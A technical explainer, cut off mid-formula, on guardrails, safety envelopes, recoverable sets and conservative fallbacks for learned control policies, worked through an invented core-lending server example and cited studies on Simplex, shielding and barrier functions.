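# Guardrails and conservative fallbacks for learned adaptation policies with tight deadlines and unreliable data

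## What a learned adaptation policy is and what a guardrail adds

A learned adaptation policy is a trained model that repeatedly uses measurements of a running system to choose changes to its settings. The setting might be the bitrate of a video, the quota of a radio cell or the number of processor cores that a server gives to one program. A guardrail is all the machinery outside the policy that limits, checks, replaces or stops its changes. Some of these policies act every few seconds and others many times a second, too often for a person to review each change first. The guardrail therefore also has to be software and finish within the same interval.

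### The control loop

Software measures the system, and the policy uses the measurements to choose a change or to leave the system as it is. Code called the actuator applies any change, and the next measurements include its effect, mixed with the effects of whatever else has happened in the meantime. Telecoms engineers often draw this loop as MAPE-K, which stands for monitor, analyse, plan and execute over a shared knowledge base. In *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, Belter and Głąbowski (2026) trace this model to earlier research on self-managing computers.

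Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, give a plain instance. Their policy controls how many copies, or replicas, of a service run on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters of machines. Every 15 seconds it receives six numbers: processor use, memory use, request rate, the response time that 95% of requests stay under, the error rate and the current number of replicas. It answers with one of five changes, from removing two replicas to adding two. The training method is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the model by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. Here the reward is

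reward = −(0.01 × replicas + penalty),

where the penalty is 1 if the service is too slow or returns too many errors in that step, and 0 otherwise. One bad step therefore weighs as much as running a hundred extra replicas for a step. A harm that the formula leaves out has no weight in training at all.

This example is invented, and its numbers stay the same throughout. A server has 32 cores and runs a customer's service. Every 100 ms, a policy chooses how many idle cores to lend to background jobs. The customer's measured use is 14 cores, accurate to within 2, so the true figure is between 12 and 16. Demand can rise by at most 3 cores per 100 ms. A correction, such as taking back lent cores, takes effect 200 ms after the event that calls for it. This time is called the reaction delay. If the guardrail overrides the policy, it lends no cores.

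### Why learned policies replace rules

*SmartHarvest* (Wang, Arya and colleagues, 2021) describes a real system close to the example and shows where hand-written rules have trouble. The system, built at Microsoft for research, lends customers' idle cores to batch jobs and revises the loan every 25 ms. Wang and colleagues ran four services that need fast responses, each on a virtual machine with 10 cores. On average only 1.3 to 2.3 cores were busy, but the average peak within a 25 ms window was between 5.2 and 7.7. A rule that always reserves a fixed number of cores must reserve enough for the peaks, which wastes most of the machine most of the time, and the right number differs between servers and from hour to hour. A moving average of recent use adapts, but it misses sharp bursts. The learned model instead predicts the next peak, and its training penalises underestimates more heavily than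 overestimates. In all the experiments, the system kept the rise in the customer's slowest response times (the 99th percentile) to 10% or less, while no single fixed reserve worked well and safely across the different services and loads.

The general reason to use a learned policy, given in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025), is that a trained model can use many more features than a rule and fit its decision to each context, while programmers write rules to work tolerably in all of them.

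Learned policies have a smaller advantage over a good rule. Zhang and colleagues compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms with the standard Kubernetes rule, which scales the number of replicas to keep processor use near 70%. The rule was the cheapest option on all six traffic patterns, excluding one algorithm that saved money by running a single replica and served users poorly as a result. On bursty traffic, however, the rule broke the service limits 30 times on average, while PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, broke them 13.7 times at 24% higher cost. The paper's abstract also reports an advantage for learned agents on sudden spikes, but the results do not support this, since the rule averaged 15.0 violations there and the best learned agent averaged 18.9.

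*ARGOS* (2026), a study of learned controllers for service orchestration, shows a similar pattern. A simple threshold rule performed about as well as the deep-learning controllers when pressure on the machines was brief, but they beat it by a wide margin when the pressure persisted. The main reason to use a learned policy is therefore its performance during difficult periods of demand, and many systems already have a reasonably good rule that the guardrail can fall back on.

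### How they fail outside their training conditions

Training covers a limited sample of conditions, and the live system may drift away from them. Simulators leave out detail, training data may lack rare events, and links fail and routes change after training ends. The policy's own actions can also push the system into states it never met in training. Engineers call an input unlike the training data out-of-distribution. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) found in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a learned video streaming policy beat a simple rule when training and operating conditions matched, but usually lost to it when they differed.

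A learned policy can perform far worse than a hand-designed one. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) tested Sage, a learned controller that decides how fast a computer sends data into a network. On a fast link with occasional packet loss, Sage sharply cut its sending rate at each loss, and its throughput was 94% lower than that of BBR, a hand-designed controller.

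Poor performance alone does not prove that the policy is at fault, since some networks are so bad that nothing works on them. Hè and colleagues therefore measure regret. For a scenario e, meaning a sequence of network conditions,

R(e) = J(π*; e) − J(π; e),

where J is the expected total reward, π is the learned policy and π* is the best available policy for that same scenario. A dead link gives both terms a low value and so a small regret. Nobody can compute the best policy exactly, so the team uses whichever of several established hand-designed controllers does best. They then searched for feasible scenarios with high regret and found losses of 43–64% for three learned controllers, covering video, sending rate and load balancing. These are worst cases that a search went looking for, and they give no idea of how often such conditions turn up in service.

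Retraining Sage on the bad scenarios recovered only part of the lost throughput and made the controller worse on ordinary traffic, because the same network weights handle every input. Hè and colleagues got better results by adding short rules outside the policy. These rules correct the action when the state matches a known risky pattern and leave it alone otherwise. The first round of rules closed 79–85% of the gap.

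### The parts of a guardrail

The monitor reads measurements and determines whether the policy may keep control. The safety envelope is the set of states and actions the system must stay within. In the invented example, it requires that the customer always have the cores it needs. The release check compares each proposed change with the envelope before the actuator receives it. If the check does not release a change, the fallback replaces it with a fixed action or hands control to a simpler controller. Pairing an advanced controller with a simpler one that can take over goes back to the Simplex architecture, which came from work on safety-critical systems.

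Suppose a reading shows the customer using 14 of a server's 32 cores. The monitor confirms that the reading is recent and possible (a reading of 40 would not be), and that conditions resemble those of training. The policy proposes to lend 18 cores, every core that looks idle. The release check allows for measurement error. The customer may already be using 16 cores, and a loan of 18 would leave it only 14. The check therefore blocks the loan, the fallback lends no cores, and the loop starts again 100 ms later with a new reading. The check would have allowed a loan of 4, because that leaves 28 cores, enough for the customer's current use and for growth before a correction takes effect.

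Not every guardrail has all of these parts. Saxena and colleagues define a guardrail more loosely, as a property to monitor and a corrective action to take when the property fails. The property can concern the model's inputs, its outputs or the behaviour of the whole system. Their example is LinnOS, a model that predicts whether a storage request will be slow so that the system can send it to another disk. Once a second, the guardrail checks how often the model wrongly sends requests to a slow disk. If the rate exceeds 5%, the guardrail turns the model off and returns the system to its default behaviour. Average delays fell after the model was turned off.

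That guardrail acts only after some requests have been delayed, which is tolerable for disk reads. For an electricity distribution network, *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) checks the policy's proposed change before it is applied. It scores how uncertain the policy is about the change, and if the score exceeds a set threshold, a conventional optimisation program makes the decision instead.

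In both designs, an unnecessary switch to the fallback (a false alarm) leaves cores idle that could have done useful work, and a failure to switch when needed (a miss) takes cores from the customer.

### Three causes of failure

A bad outcome can come from a poor policy, poor data, or a correct decision that arrives too late. A check for one of these causes can miss the others.

In the invented example, the proposal to lend 18 cores is a failure of the policy, because the reading was sound and on time but the choice was wrong. A bad reading can also cause a failure. Suppose the counter has stuck at 6 while the customer really uses 14. Lending 16 cores would be reasonable if the customer were using 6, but it leaves only 2 spare cores when demand can grow by 3 in the next 100 ms. A late decision can fail even if the reading and the choice are both right. Suppose the policy reads 14 correctly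 and sensibly decides to lend 8 cores, but the decision reaches the server 400 ms late. Demand may by then have grown by 12, to 26 cores, and the loan leaves the customer 24.

*SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) describes a software framework from Microsoft and university researchers for learned agents that run on cloud servers. The researchers injected the three faults separately into two agents and measured the damage each one caused. One agent raises processor speed when a program benefits from it, and the other is a version of the SmartHarvest core-lending agent.

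| Agent | Injected fault | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor speed | Poor data: 5% of readings impossible | Performance 17% lower | No loss |
| Processor speed | Poor policy: model always picks top speed, on a program that gains nothing from it | Power use 268% higher | 18% higher |
| Processor speed | Lateness: prediction 30 s late as the program goes idle | Power use 36% higher | 3% higher |
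| Core lending | Poor data: model learns from periods when the customer used all its cores | Slowest responses up to 40% slower | Well under 10% slower |
| Core lending | Poor policy: model keeps underestimating demand | Customer's responses slow down | Slowdown cut by up to a factor of 4 |
| Core lending | Lateness: 1 s delay as demand rises | Slowest responses up to 30% slower | Slowdown cut by up to a factor of 3 |

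SOL guards against poor data by testing every reading before the model may learn from it. To guard against a poor model, it tracks how well recent predictions turned out and, while they are bad, replaces the model's predictions with a cautious default. To handle late predictions, it gives each one an expiry time and runs the actuator separately from the model, so the actuator can act even when the model is late. If the processor-speed agent receives no valid prediction within 5 seconds, it returns the cores to normal speed.

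In the core-lending test, the counter worked correctly but still produced poor data. When a customer uses every core it has, the reading gives only a minimum for what the customer needed, and a model that learns from such readings will keep guessing too low. The impossible readings in the processor-speed test were easier to catch because a range check rejects them. A wrong but plausible value, such as a 6 in place of a 14, would pass. The experiments also ran on a single server, and the framework's own designers chose the faults.

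SOL also has a safeguard that monitors results regardless of the cause. For core lending, it measures how long the customer's programs wait for a processor and returns all the cores if the wait grows too long. This catches faults that the other checks miss, but only after they have begun to affect the customer. Wang and colleagues tested a third SOL agent, which moves data between fast and slow memory, on a workload they designed to be hard to learn. When the model stayed inaccurate for a long stretch, the result-based safeguard alone took several minutes to bring the system back within its target, whereas the check on the model's accuracy avoided that violation. The agent met its target 66% of the time with no safeguards and 90% of the time with all of them.

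## Choosing the conservative fallback

The choice of fallback affects normal operation as well as emergencies, because the guardrail must keep the policy within states from which the fallback can recover the system.

### The main choices

Engineers mostly choose among seven fallbacks.

| Fallback | Data it needs | How fast it acts | What it costs | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing: drop the change and send no command | None | At once | Little while conditions are steady | Conditions are changing, or the present setting is already too bold |
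| Hold the last setting: send it again | A stored copy of the setting | At once | Little while conditions are steady | As above, and also when the stored command is a rate of change |
| Move gradually to a preset value | The present setting and the preset | Over several control steps | Lower performance until the policy returns | The danger grows faster than the setting moves, or the preset does not suit the conditions |
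| Run an older rule | Live measurements, often the policy's own | Within one control step | The rule's weaker performance | Its inputs are faulty, or the policy has left the system in a state the rule cannot handle |
| Run a verified controller | Live measurements and an accurate model | Within a control step or two | Design and proof work, and cautious operation | The system is beyond recovery or no longer matches the model |
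| Stop | None | At once, though the system may take time to come to rest | The whole service | Stopping does damage |
| Hand over to a person | Readings the person can trust | Seconds or longer | Staff time and attention | The system needs a correction sooner |

Doing nothing and holding the last setting often have the same effect. They differ when settings expire, because doing nothing lets the setting lapse, and when the command is a rate. A robot that repeats its last turning command keeps turning, and a Kubernetes controller that repeats "add two replicas" adds two more every 15 seconds.

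A preset value needs no measurement of the system, so it is useful when sensors fail. An insulin pump can return to a preset delivery rate, and the server in the invented example returns to lending no cores. Taking cores back gradually disrupts the background jobs less, but it has to keep up with the customer's demand. Suppose the server has lent 8 cores, leaving the customer with 24, and the guardrail takes back one core every 100 ms. The first core returns after the 200 ms reaction delay. By 400 ms the customer has 27 cores but may need 28. Taking back three cores per step would keep up with the fastest growth in demand.

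The older rule is usually the controller that the learned policy replaced. Kloos and Majumdar, in *Supervisor Synthesis for Controller Upgrades*, describe a design that keeps both controllers installed. A supervisor returns control to the old one if the new one might break a safety condition, which may reduce performance. For a video player, the older rule might choose the bitrate based on how much video is buffered. The performance loss can be greatest when demand is difficult, as it was for the standard Kubernetes rule on bursty traffic.

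The designers of a verified controller have proved that it keeps the system safe, given a stated model of that system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) gives emergency braking, hovering and driving at restricted speed as examples. Such a controller may need time to start if it runs on separate hardware and has to take over stored values from a failed unit. *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* describes a prototype with a 4 ms control cycle. The prototype detected the failure, started the fallback on another unit and restored 256 bits of stored state within 5 ms, slightly more than one cycle.

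Stopping suits fail-safe systems, which end up in a harmless state when they fail. For systems that are not fail-safe, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) provides a separate safety controller. One of its demonstrations used an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting its balance. The server in the example is not fail-safe either, because shutting it down would harm the customer more than any loan of cores.

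A human operator can handle situations that nobody planned for, but needs time to notice the alarm and understand what is happening. Demand on the server can rise by 3 cores every 100 ms, so a faster fallback would have to protect the customer until the operator could act. The operator may also lack the data whose loss caused the handover, as when an autopilot disconnects after losing airspeed data. Zheng and colleagues list handing over early enough as a problem that still needs research.

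People also make unsafe choices, so the guardrail's limits should stay in force after a person takes over. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of an infusion pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine but has to remain safe whatever the patient does.

### Why "no change" is not always cautious

Keeping the current setting is only as safe as the setting itself, which can become unsafe as conditions change. Suppose the policy lent out 8 of the customer's 24 cores when the usage reading was 14, and the guardrail then stops using the policy and holds the loan. The customer may already be using 16 cores, and 300 ms later it may need 25. Returned cores take 200 ms to arrive, so the guardrail cannot hold the loan for even one 100 ms cycle before starting to take them back.

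A loan of 4 cores leaves the customer with 28. The guardrail could hold that loan for two cycles and still return the cores at 400 ms, when the customer may need all 28. Only a loan of zero is safe to hold indefinitely. The guardrail can hold the current setting through a short gap in the data, but it needs a time limit that depends on that setting.

Moving machines have the same problem. Suppose a robot travels at 1 m/s and keeps its steering straight where the path bends with a radius of 1.1 m. It will be a metre off the path in less than two seconds, even though its command has not changed.

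### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture combines an advanced controller that is not fully verified, a simple verified one, and a rule for switching between them. It began as a way to replace industrial control software without stopping the plant. In the mid-1990s, Sha and colleagues described factories that kept outdated programs because a faulty replacement could halt production.

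The usual protection at the time was to run copies of one program on several computers and use the majority's output. The copies share the same design errors, so this doesn't protect against a bad program. It also obstructs upgrades, because a new program has no effect on a minority of the computers, and a faulty one on the majority brings the system down. Sha and colleagues instead let the programs differ, as long as each meets the same requirements. The system evaluates the program in charge by its effect on the plant.

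To make that judgement, they distinguish operational states, in which the plant works normally, from mishap states, in which damage or injury occurs. Hazardous states lie between them. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state.

In the pendulum demonstration, Sha and colleagues invited the audience to insert any bugs into the control program while it ran, and they report that the control never became worse than before. Seto, Krogh and colleagues demonstrated the method on a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing (*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, 1998).

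Sha calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and explains it with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a small verified checker ensures that the fast program only rearranges the items and that its output is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or runs out of time, the slow one sorts the list. The result is always correct, but the deadline has to leave time for both programs.

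The switching rule allows a command from the advanced controller if the simple controller could still keep the system stable afterward. The rule uses this test because there may be no way to check in a control loop whether the command is correct.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is complex, while its secondary controller uses Boeing 747 control laws that had been in service for more than 25 years. Under this principle, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

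### The recoverable set

The recoverable set makes that condition exact. For a fallback F and a safety envelope S,

R = {x in S : if F takes over at state x, the system stays in S from then on}.

This must hold for every disturbance the designers allowed for. The guardrail predicts the state x′ that would follow the policy's proposed change and releases the change only if x′ is in R.

Suppose the system starts in R. If x′ is also in R, the fallback will still work at the next check, so the policy can act now. If x′ is outside R, the guardrail discards the change and starts the fallback while the present state is still recoverable. In both cases the system stays in S. This argument holds however bad the policy is, but it requires the prediction, the model of the fallback and the time allowed for switching to be correct.

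In the invented example, the fallback lends no cores and takes effect after 200 ms. With a reading of 14, the customer may be using 16 cores and may need 6 more before any come back. The largest recoverable loan is therefore

32 − (14 + 2) − (3 × 2) = 10 cores.

Lending 14 cores would leave the customer 18, enough for its present use of at most 16. The system would be inside the safety envelope but outside the recoverable set, because demand could reach 22 before the customer got the cores back.

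A slow or weak fallback shrinks the recoverable set and so restricts the policy. If returning the cores took 400 ms instead of 200 ms, the largest recoverable loan would fall from 10 cores to 4. A better fallback can therefore improve everyday performance even if it rarely runs.

Engineers calculate R from a model of the system, and damage can make that model wrong. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) point out in *RSimplex* that the original Simplex design may then fail. For example, if damaged wheels give a cart more friction, the old recoverable set may no longer apply. Their design estimates how far the system has departed from its model and switches to a more robust fallback when the estimate passes a threshold. But it assumes that the sensors and actuators still work.

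### Several fallbacks and a region built at run time

Having more than one fallback can enlarge the recoverable set, since each may be able to recover from states that another cannot. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha also proposed this. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) combines multiple fallbacks with a recoverable set that changes with the conditions, and tests the method on a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 m of a path.

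The fallbacks are two versions of a standard path-following controller. One drives at 1.0 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and usually recovers sooner. Before operation, the team divides the robot's possible states (its distance from the path and its heading error) into small cells, and the possible bends into ranges of curvature. For each range, a program calculates every route the robot could take from each cell under the fallback. It keeps the cell if all those routes stay within 1 m of the path and reach a central region where the controller is stable. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version.

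During operation, the robot estimates which bends it may meet while recovering and combines the stored results:

R_now = the intersection of R_k over all k in I,

where R_k is the recoverable set for curvature range k and I contains the ranges that the robot may meet. Ignoring bends that do not lie ahead makes R_now at least as large as a fixed set that has to be safe for all of them. At each step, the robot checks whether its predicted state is recoverable by either fallback.

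Jäger and colleagues evaluated the system in three stages. The first was a simulation using the simplified equations from which they had calculated the recoverable sets. They ran four sets of 1,000 simulations and, for three seconds in each run, reversed the steering commands of the controller in charge, which was an ordinary path follower rather than a learned policy. The robot always stayed within 1 m, even though the guardrail predicted only one 50 ms step ahead.

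The second stage added wheel slip and sensor noise in a more detailed simulator, and the third used the physical robot. The equations for the recoverable sets left out some of these effects, and predicting one step ahead was no longer enough. The table gives the largest distance from the path on circular tracks in the second and third stages, alongside the first-stage result.

| How far ahead the guardrail predicted | Simplified simulation | Detailed simulation | Physical robot |
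|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | Not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | Not tested | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | Not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

On the physical robot, only the 0.75 s prediction kept every configuration within the limit. The mathematical guarantee held for the simplified equations, and the team had to find the extra margin for the robot by trial.

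The evidence for using two fallbacks is mixed. In the simplified simulation, the guardrail with both fallbacks let the robot drift 0.44 m on average before taking over, compared with 0.39 m and 0.41 m with each fallback alone. On the physical robot with a 0.5 s prediction, the single fallbacks had no violations in 86 interventions, while the pair had three in 43. All three occurred when the guardrail switched directly to the faster fallback during a recovery. The sample is small, but switching between fallbacks may itself cause failures.

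In a final test, the main controller was a neural network trained to imitate human driving. The team set the prediction to 0.6 s, a value it had not tried on the circular tracks. In three runs on an urban course, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path and needed about one brief intervention per run, not counting those at the start and finish. Three runs provide little evidence about rare failures.

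Over 81,749 control cycles on the physical robot, the guardrail took 0.028 ms on average to make a decision and 4.13 ms at worst, well within the 50 ms control period. The worst time was nearly 150 times the average, and it is only the longest observed. Jäger and colleagues say a formal timing analysis is still needed.

### The shared-dependency test

A fallback cannot protect against the failure of a sensor, processor or network that it depends on. To find these dependencies, an engineer lists everything the fallback needs, from the first reading to the actuator, then removes each component whose failure could trigger the fallback and checks whether it still works.

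If the core counter in the invented example fails, an older rule that sets the loan from measured use fails the test because it needs the same counter. Lending no cores passes because it doesn't need the counter. If the policy runs on a central computer and the network link to the server fails, a command to return the cores can't reach the server, so the server needs its own timer that ends the loan when messages stop. If the software that moves cores between programs fails, neither fallback can return the cores.

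A fallback whose code is correct can still fail if it shares a processor with other software. Sha therefore requires proof that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller and that the simple controller will always run on time. The 1995 design gives the safety controller a higher priority, so a runaway program cannot take all of the controller's processor time.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) separates the two more strictly. Its neural network runs under Linux, while the sensing, monitor, simple controller and actuator commands run under a separate operating system suited to tight deadlines. Software called a hypervisor keeps the two operating systems apart on one chip. If Linux crashes or stalls, the fallback can continue, but a failure of the whole chip stops both. Separate computers would avoid this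 but would add size, weight and power consumption.

Other designs move the fallback into hardware. *The System-Level Simplex Architecture* also covers faults in the operating system and the microprocessor. In tests, a pendulum system built this way withstood injected controller and operating-system faults. *Example of how to use CompactRIO for fail-safe control* (2008) describes a simpler industrial design, in which a programmable circuit stores a safe value for every output and monitors the main controller for failure.

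Sha and colleagues also built a version with three computers that can keep working if any one of them fails. When the computer in charge violates the safety conditions, the others replace it within twice the longest sampling period in the group. If that period is 100 ms, the replacement could take 200 ms, which is the whole reaction delay in the server example.

Since one fallback rarely passes the test for every fault, a system may need several. The server could use an older rule when only the policy has failed, a loan of zero when the readings are unreliable, and its own timer when the network is down. The delivery robot's two fallbacks do not cover different faults in this way, because both depend on the robot's position relative to the path. Jäger and colleagues injected faults into the steering commands, not the position data.

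## Setting the safety envelope and limiting each action

In the server example, the safety envelope requires only that the customer's demand plus the loan not exceed 32 cores. The limit on each loan has to be stricter, to allow for measurement error and the reaction delay.

### Deriving the limit

The 10-core limit at a reading of 14 is one case of a general formula:

L_max = C − (m + e + g × d),

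where C is the number of cores, m the latest reading, e its largest error, g the most that demand can grow in one control step, and d the reaction delay in steps. The sum in brackets is the highest demand possible before a correction takes effect, which is 22 cores in the example. Because the reaction delay includes the wait for the next reading, an engineer who counted only the time to move the cores would set the limit too high. Every new reading changes the limit: at a reading of 17 it falls to 7 cores, and at 11 it rises to 13.

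With 10 cores lent, the customer runs short of cores when its true demand passes 22. Demand can grow by 6 cores before the fallback takes effect, so the fallback has to start while true demand is still 16 or less. The reading may be 2 cores too low, so the guardrail has to switch as soon as the reading passes 14. The switching boundary is therefore 2 cores inside the recoverable set and 8 cores inside the envelope.

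Some designers calculate the recoverable set as if the fallback acted immediately. In this example, that set would extend to a demand of 22, and the switching boundary would have to lie the full 8 cores inside it. The delivery robot tested by Jäger and colleagues used stored sets calculated this way, and its guardrail provided the margin by predicting up to 0.75 s ahead.

Moving machines need one more term because they keep moving while they brake. In a review of guardrails for robots and vehicles, Barak Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives the stopping distance as

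d_stop = v × τ + v² / (2a) + margin,

where v is the speed, τ the delay and a the braking deceleration. A warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 s, braking of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, needs 0.3 + 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.95 m. If it can be sure of only 0.8 m of clear floor, the guardrail must not release the command.

### Assumptions that can void the limit

The 10-core limit holds only if all its inputs are right. The table shows what happens to a customer left with 22 cores when one or more inputs are wrong.

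| What is actually true | Demand when the cores return | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| The reading is 4 too low, not 2 | 24 | 2 cores |
| Demand grows by 4 per step, not 3 | 24 | 2 cores |
| The delay is 300 ms, not 200 ms | 25 | 3 cores |
| One of the 32 cores has failed | 22, with 21 available | 1 core |
| Demand grows by 4 per step and the delay is 300 ms | 28 | 6 cores |

Growth and delay multiply, so the two errors together cost more than the sum of their separate effects.

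Engineers can measure the delay and the counter's error on the machine. The growth limit is the weakest assumption because it describes the customer's behaviour, and nothing on the server enforces it. In the SmartHarvest experiments, for example, the services often peaked several cores above their average use within 25 ms.

The guardrail can check for evidence that an assumption is false. If demand grows by at most 3 cores between readings and each reading is within 2 cores of the truth, the reading can rise by at most 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 cores. A rise from 14 to 22 therefore proves that at least one assumption is wrong. But the customer may already be short of cores by then, and many violations produce smaller rises that this test cannot detect.

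### Methods for limiting an action

Six methods are in common use, from a simple comparison to a plan that the guardrail recalculates at every step.

| Method | Rule | Model it needs | Work per decision | What it guarantees if the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bound | Minimum ≤ action ≤ maximum | None while running | Two comparisons | The action stays in range |
| Rate limit | Change since the last action ≤ r | None while running | A subtraction and a comparison | The setting cannot jump |
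| Shielding | Every possible next state must be in a precomputed safe region | A finite list of states and possible moves between them | A table lookup | The system never breaks the stated rule |
| Projection | Use the nearest action that meets the limits | Formulas for the limits | One comparison, or a small optimisation | The action meets the current limits |
| Control barrier function | Limit how fast the system approaches the edge of the envelope | Equations of motion | Usually a small optimisation | The system stays in the safe set |
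| Predictive safety filter | A complete safe plan must follow the action | Equations of motion, a bound on their error and a final safe region | An optimisation over the whole plan | The system stays within its limits, with a stated probability |

### Fixed bounds and rate limits

A fixed bound has to be safe in the worst conditions the server will meet. A bound of 10 cores is correct at a reading of 14, but at a reading of 20 the safe loan is only 4. If the customer sometimes uses all 32 cores, the only safe fixed bound is zero. Fixed bounds are still useful for rejecting impossible commands, such as a loan of 40 cores, because they work even when every sensor has failed.

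A rate limit prevents sudden jumps, but a policy can still reach an unsafe setting in small steps. A policy allowed to lend 2 more cores per step can go from lending none to lending 18 in 0.9 s. The limit should apply only in the risky direction, when the policy lends more cores, so that it never slows the return of cores to the customer.

Limits on how often a setting may change also require a safety margin. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre hot water tank whose valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to reduce wear. Up to 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. If the valve opens at 93 litres and no water leaves, the tank holds 99 litres before the valve can close again, so the controller may not open it above 93 litres. The tank can lose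 3 litres while the valve has to stay closed, so the controller keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. The three-second rule acts as a reaction delay, and the margin is again a rate multiplied by a time.

### Shielding

Alshiekh and colleagues set the tank's limits using shielding, in which a program calculates in advance which actions to forbid in each state. An engineer first writes the safety rule, such as "the tank never overflows", in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The engineer also supplies a simplified model that lists everything the environment might do.

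The program then treats control as a game. The environment makes the worst move that the model allows, the controller replies, and the controller loses if the system ever breaks the rule. Solving the game gives W, the set of states from which the controller can always avoid losing. The shield allows

A(x) = {a : every state that may follow a is in W}.

This makes the shield intervene early. If a car is heading for a cliff, the shield prevents it from keeping its speed while there is still room to brake. W is at least as large as the recoverable set of any single fallback in the same model, because the controller may use any sequence of actions to stay safe.

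The tank's game had 602 states, and the program produced the shield in less than a second. A simple shield for the server could be a table of 33 possible readings by 33 possible loans, or 1,089 entries. Each added variable multiplies the size of the table, so engineers have to leave out details that do not affect safety.

The shield can sit before the policy and give it a list of allowed actions, or after the policy and replace any forbidden choice. The second arrangement suits a policy that is already trained. If the policy ranks several actions, the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. *Follow the STARs* (2025) explains that a separate shield treats the policy as a black box, whereas engineers who build the safety rule into the policy have to produce a new policy when the objectives or conditions change.

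Shielding protects the system only from events that the model includes. In their game, Alshiekh and colleagues counted any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, since no controller can prepare for behaviour the model omits. A server shield built for demand growth of 3 cores per step therefore offers no protection if demand grows by 5 cores in a step.

In simulation, a neural network learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, while an unshielded one was still crashing when the test ended. In *Seaquest*, a submarine video game, a shield stopped the submarine from running out of oxygen without changing the learner's performance.

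### Projection to the nearest safe action

A guardrail can replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one instead of discarding it:

a_safe = the action in A_safe that minimises ‖a − a_policy‖,

where A_safe is the set of actions that meet the limits. In the server example, any loan from 0 to 10 is safe, so a proposal to lend 18 becomes a loan of 10. The example's own guardrail would lend nothing. For the warehouse robot with 0.8 m of clear floor, projection would reduce the speed from 1.2 m/s to about 1.04 m/s.

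Projection also avoids large swings in the loan near the limit. Suppose the readings alternate between 14 and 15 while the policy keeps proposing a loan of 10 cores. A guardrail that sets the loan to zero whenever it refuses a proposal would repeatedly take back all 10 cores and lend them again. Projection would only switch the loan between 10 and 9.

But projection puts the system right at the limit and uses the entire margin. It also keeps following a policy that may be badly wrong, and it cannot produce an action if none meets the limits. According to Or, the action, the state and the limits must also be in a form the filter can calculate with. This is easy for a loan, but a rule such as "do not startle pedestrians" has no obvious formula.

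### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how fast the system may approach the edge of its envelope. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, define a function h of the system's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. They then require

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function and α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, it has to fall more slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. A system that starts in the safe set and always meets this condition stays there. Earlier versions did not let h fall anywhere, which ruled out harmless movements far from the edge.

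Suppose a program sets a car's speed, h is the distance to the car ahead beyond the required minimum, and α(h) is 0.5 × h per second. The car may then close the gap at 10 m/s at most when h is 20 m, and at 1 m/s at most when h is 2 m.

The guardrail searches the actions that meet the barrier condition for the one nearest to the policy's proposal. In many machines, the command enters the equations of motion linearly, so the search is a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance under linear limits. *Characterizing Safety* (2019) shows that this problem has at most one solution and gives conditions under which the action changes smoothly with the state. For some barrier functions, *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) gives the solution as a formula, so the controller does not need to run an optimiser.

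Ames and colleagues applied the method to simulated cruise control and lane keeping. Their controller treats safety as a strict limit and the performance goal as a preference. If the set speed is faster than the car ahead, the controller slows the car below the set speed to keep a safe distance.

Finding a suitable h is much harder than using one. Jäger and colleagues call constructing a valid h for a nonlinear system with limited actuators an open problem, and they chose the Simplex architecture for their robot instead. If h ignores the limits of the brakes, the condition may eventually require more braking than the car has, and no action will satisfy it. The optimisation is also harder when the command enters the equations nonlinearly, and engineers have trouble proving how long it may take. Near the edge, small changes in the state can turn the limit on and off repeatedly, which makes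 the actuator chatter and wears it out.

The guarantee also depends on the equations used to model the system. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that, under disturbances, the system may leave the safe set but remain within an enlarged version of it. The designer therefore has to make the original set small enough that the enlarged one is also safe. Measurement errors require a further adjustment.

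### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter releases an action only if it can find a complete safe plan that begins with it. At each step, the filter described by Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, solves this problem:

minimise ‖u_policy − u_0‖

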